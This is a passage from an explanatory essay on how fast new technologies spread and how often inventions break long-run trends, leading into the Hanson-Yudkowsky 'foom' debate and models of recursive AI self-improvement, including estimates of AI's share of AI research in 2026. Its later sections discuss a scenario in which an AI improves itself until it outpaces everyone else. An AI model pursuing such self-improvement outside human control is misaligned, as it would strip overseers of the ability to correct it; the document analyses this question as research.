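Bento and Wilson measured the early years separately. They call these years the formative phase, when companies try out designs, find their first customers and build up suppliers. The phase starts with the first product that leads to continuing sales and ends when 2.5 percent of potential users have adopted the technology. For 16 energy technologies, including steam engines, cars, washing machines and mobile phones, it lasted 22 years on average, ranging from 4 years for a method of refining oil to 85 years for stationary steam engines.

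After those 22 years, nearly all potential users have yet to adopt the technology. In the worked example above, adoption takes another 26 years to rise from 2.5 to 90 percent, for a total of almost 50 years.

The result again depends on definitions. When Bento and Wilson counted from the first prototype to the latest plausible end of the formative phase, the average rose from 22 years to 75. For wind power it rose from 15 years to 115, because inventors built wind turbines in the 1890s but steady commercial production in Denmark did not begin until more than eighty years later.

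Technologies that could directly replace an existing one had shorter formative phases. Wind turbines could supply an existing electricity grid, whereas steam engines brought a new kind of power to mines and workshops that had to be rebuilt around it. Machine size did not explain the differences. Bento and Wilson used their own judgement to decide which technologies counted as replacements, so knowing the outcomes could have influenced their choices, but Gross and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure.

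### The dispute over quick energy transitions

Studies like these have led many energy researchers to conclude that replacing fossil fuels must take generations. Benjamin Sovacool (2016), in *How Long Will It Take?*, disputed this with examples of quick change. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 4 percent in 1970 to almost 40 percent in 1982. A Chinese government programme brought better cooking stoves to more than 100 million rural homes in under twenty years. Sovacool argued that governments can choose to speed up a transition, and that past averages are a poor guide to deliberate ones.

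Arnulf Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet replied in *Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons of the Temporal Dynamics of Energy Transitions* (2016). According to Gross and colleagues' summary of the reply, in most of the quick cases a new technology replaced an old one, had already proved itself in another market or gave its users obvious benefits. Transitions are slow when several technologies, networks and institutions have to change together, when developers need a long time to test new concepts, or when the benefits go mainly to society rather than the buyer.

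France fits this reply well. The French utility built most of its reactors to a licensed American design, after other countries had spent two decades developing nuclear power. The reactors also supplied an existing grid.

French nuclear power is also one of the 13 technologies in Gross and colleagues' sample, where it took 39 years. They list Danish wind power among the rapid transitions too, though their own figure for it is 40 years. The long and short figures are consistent because the long ones start with an invention and the short ones start when a country begins to install a technology that already works. Sovacool's cases show how fast a determined government can deploy a mature technology, but not that the technology could have matured much faster.

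In the takeoff debate, the dispute is over how mature the decisive invention would be. A robot factory with a reliable design, whose products fitted existing supply chains, would resemble French nuclear power in 1970, while a first prototype would be closer to nuclear power in 1941. Davidson and MacAskill's doubling time of a week would require far faster growth than anything in either set of cases, and even Binder's yearly doubling is four times the growth rate that Kramer and Haigh found for new energy sources.

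### Whether the lags are getting shorter

If technologies spread faster with each generation, the historical averages overstate how long a new invention would take to spread. The evidence of this acceleration is strongest for the time from a product's first sale to its takeoff. In Bayus and colleagues' list, the 15 products first sold before 1945 took an average of 19 years to take off. The eight first sold between 1946 and 1960 took 11 years, and the seven first sold between 1970 and 1984 took just over 6.

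Part of this fall could be due to the study's publication date, 2002. A product from 1984 that needed 20 years to take off could not have appeared in it, so only quick products from that period could enter the sample. The products from 1946 to 1960 are a fairer comparison because they had at least 42 years to take off before publication, longer than any wait in the list. The drop from 19 years to 11 is therefore probably real for products of this kind.

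Kohli and colleagues' data have the same problem. Household products that went on sale before 1950 took an average of 24 years to reach peak sales, and later ones took 12. But the later average leaves out video recorders, compact disc players, personal computers and mobile phones, because their sales had not yet peaked. If each of these took 25 years, the later average would be 16, and the gap would shrink from 12 years to 8.

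Kohli and colleagues found almost no trend in the time between a product's last patent and its launch, which had a correlation of 0.02 with the year of launch. Bento and Wilson also found no clear acceleration among energy technologies. Excluding the stationary steam engine, the formative phase averaged about 20 years for the eight older technologies and 15 for the seven most recent, but the recent ones ranged from 4 to 35 years.

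Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies first arrived in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies arrived faster, though this trend could be exaggerated because they had less time to show long lags. Widespread use comes later than arrival. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they got new technologies but falling further behind in how widely they used them.

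Some of the real shortening comes from a change in the products. The later products in Kohli and colleagues' sample were much more likely to be consumer electronics. Dishwashers went on sale when many homes had no electricity, while video recorders plugged into sockets and televisions that people already had. Earlier generations had already made much of the investment that the later products needed. A new technology that can use existing networks should therefore spread faster than the old averages suggest, but one that needs its own networks may not.

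### Inventions that never reach users

All of the product and energy studies leave out failures. Gross and colleagues chose technologies already widely used in at least some markets, partly because good data exist for them. Bayus and colleagues argue that this is less of a problem than it seems, because many successes once looked like failures. Anyone judging the electric vacuum cleaner in 1925, 14 years after its first sale, would have called it a failure, yet its sales took off in the 1930s. Bayus and colleagues also ran a statistical test for this bias and found none, but they ran it by dividing the successes into two groups, so it could not detect bias from leaving out products that never took off.

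One sample from medical research includes failures. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) examines 101 papers from 1979–1983 in which scientists had claimed that a laboratory finding could lead to a new treatment or method of prevention. By 2002, researchers had tested 27 of the findings in randomised trials, regulators had licensed five for use in patients, and doctors were using only one widely.

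A study of only those five would have found an average lag of less than 23 years, because no more than 23 years had passed. But about 95 percent of the discoveries had not led to a licensed treatment, so the median lag for the whole group was more than two decades, and most of the discoveries may never lead to one.

The delay for successful medical treatments is similar to that for other technologies. *Life Cycle of Translational Research for Medical Interventions* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2008) took treatments that widely cited clinical studies had reported to be beneficial and traced each back to its first description. The median gap between the first description and the widely cited study was 24 years. Later research contradicted some of the reported benefits or found them to be smaller, so not every treatment in the sample was a lasting success.

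The omission of failed technologies matters less if we assume that a self-replicating factory would work and be worth building. The record of successful technologies is then the right comparison, and it suggests that widespread use would come decades after the first laboratory version. If engineers have only demonstrated a promising prototype, the medical record is a closer comparison, and most of the discoveries in it had not led to practical use within twenty years.

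## How often one invention breaks a long-run trend

Adoption lags show how long people took to start using an invention, but not how much it improved on what they already had. If most inventions are small steps along an existing trend, few could set off a takeoff on their own, however quickly they spread. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tries to measure how often technology departs from its earlier trend. Its researchers collected historical records for 38 measures of technology, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the price of books. They then looked for discontinuities, or jumps in progress, and measured the size of each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled.

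### Converting a jump into years

When a trend rises by a steady amount each year, the calculation is

years ahead = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record

The highest temperature at which any known superconductor carried electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a year after IBM physicists discovered superconducting ceramics, a new ceramic raised the record from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to just over 90. At the old pace, that rise would have taken 146 years. The rise took only one year, so the ceramic was about 145 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts puts the figure at 140 years.

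Other trends grow by a steady percentage, so the researchers compare ratios instead of differences. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, or two doublings. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old pace, though AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years. If explosives had instead improved by a fixed amount each year, the first nuclear weapons would have been three million years ahead of the trend.

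The choice of curve can also make a jump look much smaller. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts estimates that it was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were growing by a steady amount or percentage each year. But warships of the time were growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that fits them, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

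### How common jumps are

The 38 trends contained 88 jumps of at least ten years of progress. Much of the data was so patchy or erratic that a jump of this size was unremarkable, and Grace (2020), one of the researchers, judged only 20 to be clear breaks. Ten events produced clear breaks of more than a century of progress: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and the 1987 superconductor.

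Twelve of the 38 trends, about a third, had at least one large, clear break. This is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps. On average, these breaks accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The published case studies do not cover the steam engine or the electric motor.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried a less selective sample of 50 technologies in the comments on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (2021), a debate among AI safety researchers. Judging from their histories, he marked 12 of them, or 24 percent, as having had a plausible big jump, including aviation, radar, aluminium and the transistor. He did not measure trends, and other commenters disputed some of his cases. One pointed out that computing power per dollar grew at almost the same rate before and after 1959, when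 engineers invented the type of transistor he had in mind.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that 24 percent was a reasonable chance of a jump at some point in a technology's history, but that the chance of one just as AI reaches human level was below 5 percent. Much of the difference comes from timing, because a 24 percent chance of a big jump over a century, spread evenly, is a chance of under 3 percent in any particular decade. Shah also argued that nuclear weapons relied on new physics, and he saw nothing comparable in AI.

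### Features jump more often than whole industries

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. A feature, such as the size of a ship, is desirable but only part of a product's purpose. A performance measure, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, is closer to the purpose itself. The last group in the table combines several rarer types, including measures of whole industries and of society.

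| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump of over 10 years | With a jump of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as the brightness of lamps and lasers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| All others, such as books produced or deaths from syphilis | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Designers can push one feature very far if they sacrifice others. The gun that shelled Paris fired 25 miles into the air, while the previous record AI Impacts found was about one mile. But its shells were small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The 1858 telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in how fast a 140-character message could cross the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped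 working after about a month.

In the table's last row, only the number of books produced in Western Europe has jumps. Its data points are 50 or 100 years apart, and Grace did not consider any of the jumps clear.

An economy's output is the combined output of thousands of industries, so it is more like the measure in the last row than like the size of ships. The first factory that can copy itself might make a far larger share of its own parts than any earlier machine could. But if its products cost more than an ordinary factory's, the economy would not grow faster until engineers brought the new factory's costs down.

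These groups are too small to show exactly how much the type of measure matters. Fifteen of the 22 trends in product features and product performance had jumps. If those 15 had been distributed at random among the 22, two or fewer of the six performance trends would have had jumps about one time in 19. The same calculation comparing the eight trends in the last row with product features gives about one in 430. But both calculations treat the trends as independent, and some measure nearly the same thing, such as the tonnage and displacement of the same warships. Warships and tall structures account for roughly half of the 88 jumps. The general pattern is plausible, but a different choice of subjects could have changed the numbers a good deal.

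### Four famous inventions

Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the trend in energy per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though it calls its evidence on cost weak. Air forces cared about weight because a single aircraft had to carry the bomb, while a mining company would have cared about the price.

Penicillin did not put the decline in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases doctors used it against, even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. According to Grace, the existing drug worked about as well when patients took it, but it was so unpleasant that many probably did not complete the treatment. This result covers only syphilis, and penicillin may have broken the trend for infections that had no good earlier treatment.

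Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in how much cotton one person could clean in a day. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 look like much bigger jumps, though missing records could explain them. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Whitney's gin and continued to grow at about the same rate afterward. People kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

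AlexNet was the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. The best entry mislabelled 28.2 percent of images in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken about four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. But the trend is based on a single year's improvement, so a slightly better or worse winner in 2011 would have changed the estimate considerably. The estimate also leaves out AlexNet's main effect, which was to lead many AI researchers to switch to neural networks.

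### Jumps and lasting growth

Faster progress does not always follow a jump. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, which never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss, remained the largest ship by many measures for about forty years.

Other jumps did come with faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. After the ceramic superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times the old rate. The maximum brightness of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year before the 1940s, then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

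Grace describes this link as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI capability would be a reason to expect further fast progress in that capability, but weaker evidence that the economy would grow faster. After the printing press changed the output of a whole industry, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43, which is still growth of only 1.6 percent a year.

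### Christiano and Yudkowsky on smooth progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over this history on 14 and 15 September 2021, and MIRI, the AI research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript. Christiano's main claim was that fields with many competitors and a lot of money advance smoothly, because someone has usually already made the easy improvements. He expected large jumps mainly in neglected fields. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes in 1903, partly because the first one would be worth so little. Aircraft had to become much better than the Wright brothers' Flyer before they were useful, and by then a whole industry was working on them.

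The records for crossing the Atlantic fit this account quite well. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, which the fastest ocean liners averaged in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and aeroplanes kept getting faster for 16 years before one had the range to cross. In 1919 a modified bomber made the crossing at about four times the speed of a liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of delivering a military payload. Airlines did not begin regular passenger flights across the North Atlantic until 1939.

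But the same records support Yudkowsky's view that gradual improvement can have a sudden effect when it crosses a threshold. He argued that someone with 95 percent of the technology for building a self-replicating organism might get less than 10 percent of the impact. A factory is a less extreme case, because its owner can buy the missing 5 percent of its parts as long as suppliers can keep up. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, but its rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

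Yudkowsky also doubted that investors find every profitable step early. Far more people compete in financial markets than in AI research, yet markets had been slow to react to Covid-19 and to the trouble in American mortgages before the 2008 crisis. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Companies were spending billions on software, but hardly any of it on Go, when DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky concluded that people in a well-funded, crowded field can still neglect the approach that turns out to matter.

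Christiano replied that Go was the sort of neglected problem where he would expect a jump, and he estimated its size. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for the extra computing power and for tests that probably overstated the new program's strength, he settled on about ten years. Yudkowsky suspected that people could always find a scale that made a surprise look predictable afterwards.

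Progress in chess, which programmers had worked on much harder, was smoother. AI Impacts found no jump ten years ahead of the trend between 1984 and 2018, though a point in 2008 stood out at four years ahead. This supports Christiano's view, but two board games are little evidence. The nuclear bomb is a harder case for him, because governments had always spent heavily on explosives. He called it the outer limit of what he found plausible. He also pointed out that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's munitions spending, and that the bomb needed several more years and much more money before it gave far more destruction per dollar.

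Christiano and Yudkowsky later found one disagreement they could test: whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by about two to one because he had given the result about twice the probability. But a DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, so progress was faster than Christiano expected but not sudden.

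### Large and small advances in AI algorithms

AI improves partly because developers use more computing power and partly because better algorithms need less of it for the same result. If algorithms improve through many small advances, as Hanson also expects, one laboratory is unlikely to pull far ahead with a single idea. A few very large advances would make such a lead more likely.

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The largest single invention of that period was probably the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes all the words in a passage at once. They estimated that it cut the necessary computing power about sevenfold, which equals about two years of progress at the average pace. Even the field's best-known invention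 therefore looked like a modest jump.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different result by testing inventions directly. They started from an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important inventions from small models, the efficiency losses multiplied together to less than a factor of 10. Other inventions in the research literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

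The researchers then trained transformers and an older design, the LSTM, which reads one word at a time, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with more computing power, while many other inventions gave about the same advantage at every size. By extending these results to the largest models, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. This extrapolation is a weak point because nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computing power as the largest transformers.

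Small advances can still add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes in January 2025. This took about twenty successive entries, which cut the time by an average of about 13 percent each. But contestants started with a transformer, and some of their gains came from using the hardware better. The contest shows how much people can improve a good design, but it doesn't measure how much a new design would help.

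Gundlach and colleagues' result partly reconciles the two views, because one large invention can produce a smooth trend. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one in a small test, and its advantage triples each time developers use ten times more computing power. After six tenfold increases, it is 1,458 times as efficient as the old design. If developers need ten years to build computers that large, the gains from this one design arrive gradually over those ten years.

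The next such invention might arrive more abruptly, because the large computers already exist. Developers could get most of the 1,458-fold gain as soon as they trained a large model with the new design. They might not realise this at first, since a small test would show only the twofold improvement. The gain would also be in computing power, which is one cost among several, so the AI systems would not necessarily be worth 1,458 times as much to users.

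## The argument from computing: tools that improve tools

Engineers use computers to design better computers, and programmers use software to write better software. In principle, an industry that makes its own tools could improve faster and faster, because each improvement would speed up the next. If the effect were strong enough, one firm with unusually good tools might outgrow everyone else.

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in blog posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself, within weeks or hours, until it is far more capable than anything else. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they held a live debate in June 2011 and returned to the subject in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to the speed, whereas Hanson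 objected to the idea that a small team would achieve this alone.

### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes tools aid one another in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they can all improve together quickly. He thought such bursts usually ended soon, and that very few had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

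Hanson then described an imaginary firm, UberTool, that is looking for investors. UberTool has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually well, and it plans to spend millions on them. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main advances for its own toolmakers. Once its costs are far below everyone else's, it will enter most industries and dominate them. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success might attract investors, so Hanson asked what evidence could justify believing that such a chance exists.

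The closest real case he knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer. In 1962, at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. His team built a working hypertext system, in which readers follow links between documents. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, along with email, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. He had recognised the most powerful invention of his century early, understood that its tools would improve one another, and led a skilled team for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

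Hanson concluded that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from traveling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software. In David's history of the electric motor, factories likewise gained little until toolmakers, architects and power companies had each solved problems of their own.

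One failed laboratory is weak evidence for a general rule, and Engelbart never tried to keep his inventions secret, whereas UberTool would have. The loss of funding might also have been bad luck. Hanson offers stronger evidence when he observes that the team's tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

### What lets a leader pull away

Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in a field gets ahead of the others. One is what he called lumpy design, where quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. Suppose a product earns points for each design choice that succeeds, and each choice has an even chance of succeeding. With a single choice worth 100 points, every firm scores either 100 or zero, while with a hundred choices worth one point each, about two thirds of firms score between 45 and 55.

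A leader also gains more if early wins make later ones easier, or if it can acquire a valuable resource cheaply before others do. Information leaks narrow the gap because rivals copy the best design, and shared standards make copying easier. Firms that buy from one another also share in one another's success. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more evenly than some earlier innovations mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work.

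In a 2010 post, Hanson compared minds to cities. Land in and around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how the city was organised. Anyone who found a deep theory of cities could in principle build a better city and make trillions, yet nobody worries that someone will conquer the world with a secret theory of cities. Cities work because people have got many interdependent details right, and Hanson expected minds to improve in the same gradual way.

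Whether AI is like this is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gain in language models came from the switch to transformers, which suggests that AI design is fairly lumpy. But researchers at Google published the transformer, and competing laboratories adopted it. An inventor gains little lasting advantage from a large advance if competitors can read about it.

### Better tools and unchanged minds

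In his reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have succeeded as UberTool, but for a different reason. Engelbart's software made it easier to cut and paste text, but it didn't change the processes in the brain that produce good sentences and ideas, including in the brains of the software's designers. Suppose Engelbart expected to make writers 20 percent more productive but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, and even less of it would help anyone invent better software. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading a lot into a single paper of Engelbart's.

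His simplest example is an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If its makers run it on its own code, it may become 50 percent faster. But the faster compiler still rewrites programs in the same way, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

Yudkowsky described the difference with *k*, a number from nuclear physics that gives how many new neutrons each neutron in a chain reaction leads to. If each gain leads to another gain *k* times as large, then for *k* below 1

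total gain = first gain × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = first gain ÷ (1 − *k*)

When *k* is 0.1, a first gain of 20 percent grows to about 22 percent and stops. When *k* is 0.9, the total gain is ten times the first. When *k* is 1 or more, the gains never stop. A small team has a low *k* because most of the technology it uses comes from outside. If it makes 1 percent of the progress it relies on and becomes 50 percent more productive, that progress speeds up by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky was largely using numbers to restate Hanson's point about outside contributors.

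Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could change the thing that does the improving. A person who designs a better system for storing information still has the same memory afterwards, but an AI that designs a better way to store and retrieve its own memories can install it and use it to work on the next improvement. This is recursive improvement, in which a process produces something that improves the process itself. He compared it to using the interest on a bond to buy more bonds, so that the interest grows each year instead of staying the same, as it would if the owner spent it.

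He expected such a process either to stop almost at once or to grow explosively. EURISKO, an early AI program, had stopped early. It rewrote some of its own rules of thumb, used the new ones to make a few more changes, and then ran out of improvements. Steady progress would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely, partly because human brains had evolved without any sign of diminishing returns. Hanson answered that earlier innovations had also opened up new ways to grow, so the dispute was about how similar AI would be to them, and neither had a measurement that could settle it.

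### When feedback makes progress accelerate

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, state a condition that researchers can try to measure. They ask how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, and call this number *r*. If *S* is the efficiency of the software and *X* is the total research so far, both measured relative to a starting year, then

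*S* = *X*<sup>*r*</sup>

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it does twice as much research each month. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2

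With *r* at 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 19 percent longer even though the AI works twice as fast. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research and takes 11 percent less time. The table shows both cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if *r* = 0.8 | Months needed if *r* = 1.2 |
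|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 14 | 11 |
| Third | 17 | 10 |
| Fifth | 24 | 8 |
| Seventh | 34 | 6 |
| Tenth | 57 | 4 |
| All ten | 295 (about 25 years) | 75 (about 6 years) |

If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about nine years, so *r* must fall before then. Davidson and colleagues note that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve. Their example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion, but has grown more slowly since.

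The formula also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that steady progress would need a remarkable coincidence. With *r* at 1.1, the time per doubling halves only after eleven doublings, when the software is about 2,000 times as efficient. With *r* at 0.9, progress takes nine doublings to slow to half its original speed. Progress could therefore look fairly steady for years with *r* on either side of the threshold, and an observer might not know which.

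Estimates of *r* vary widely. Davidson and colleagues cite 1.4 for programs that recognise images, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. For AI software as a whole, they report a best estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. For computer chips, they estimate an *r* of around 4 after allowing for the easiest improvements running out. They would lower it further because current chip technology is approaching physical limits, but they still expect it to be well above 1. When AI improves both software and chips, they add the two values. Feedback through chips would be slower than through software because new designs don't help until someone manufactures them.

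All these figures come from periods when people did the research, so they apply to automated research only if AI systems run into the same difficulties. Davidson and colleagues call their paper a rough note and express limited confidence in its conclusions.

### The effect of fixed computing power

Both runs in the table treat research as pure thought, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 percent for experiments. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer might be enough to run a mind about as capable as a human one. If so, a small team could have kept its work to itself much more easily than today's laboratories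 can.

Suppose thought and experiments matter equally, so that

research per month = √(thinking × experiments)

If the number of experiments is fixed, software that thinks twice as fast raises research output by only 41 percent. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency now takes 26 percent longer than the last, and the tenth takes eight years. More generally, if the exponent on thinking is *a* instead of one half, progress accelerates only when *r* × *a* is above 1, which requires *a* to be above 0.83 when *r* is 1.2. The example somewhat understates progress, because better software may also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and Davidson and colleagues had already lowered their estimate of *r* to allow for limited computing power.

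Better algorithms may also need bigger computers before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = computing power × (algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is smaller)

If computing power stays at 100, raising the quality of algorithms from 10 to 100 lifts capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising quality further, to 1,000, adds nothing. The true limit might be looser, since researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected computers to keep growing. If computing power stopped growing, they would probably look for different ones.

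The length of each development cycle also limits speed. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) uses the ratio of how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity to how much harder that gain makes further progress. This ratio equals *r* if AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, gains amplify themselves when the ratio is above 1. But an improvement helps with research only after developers have built and tested the next system. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an improvement's effect can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or 2.25-fold a year, however much research AI does in between. An explosion within hours or weeks would need an AI that could change itself directly, as Yudkowsky imagined, without a long training run each time.

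The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues. This growth in computing power means AI can improve very quickly even if its contribution to its own research is too weak to sustain acceleration. Burtsev warns that rapid progress alone does not show that anyone has crossed the threshold.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

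AI now does part of the work of building AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from AI companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better research decisions than the company's human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

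Other results are less impressive. The newest models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they usually failed at complex debugging. Lines of code are also a poor measure of research, because AI makes code much easier to write.

To judge whether the feedback could sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate that algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, which puts *r* at about 1. They also find that one extra point on the index corresponds to roughly 15 percent more efficiency. One more point would therefore have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for each gain to lead to another of the same size.

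Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of how much each point of AI capability raises engineers' productivity, so they estimate it roughly from a survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 percent a point. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey of technical workers by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capability, whose respondents reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 percent a point.

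The conclusion that AI is still below the threshold depends heavily on the inputs. Some estimates put the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent, below the 9 percent implied by Anthropic's survey. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold.

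An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain in productivity had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. A better test would compare similar research teams using successive models, but no laboratory has published such a comparison.

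Forecasters have been just as uncertain. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study on whether effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record, gave it 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Even if Clark is right, progress might not accelerate, because an AI could do all the research and each improvement could still be harder than the last.

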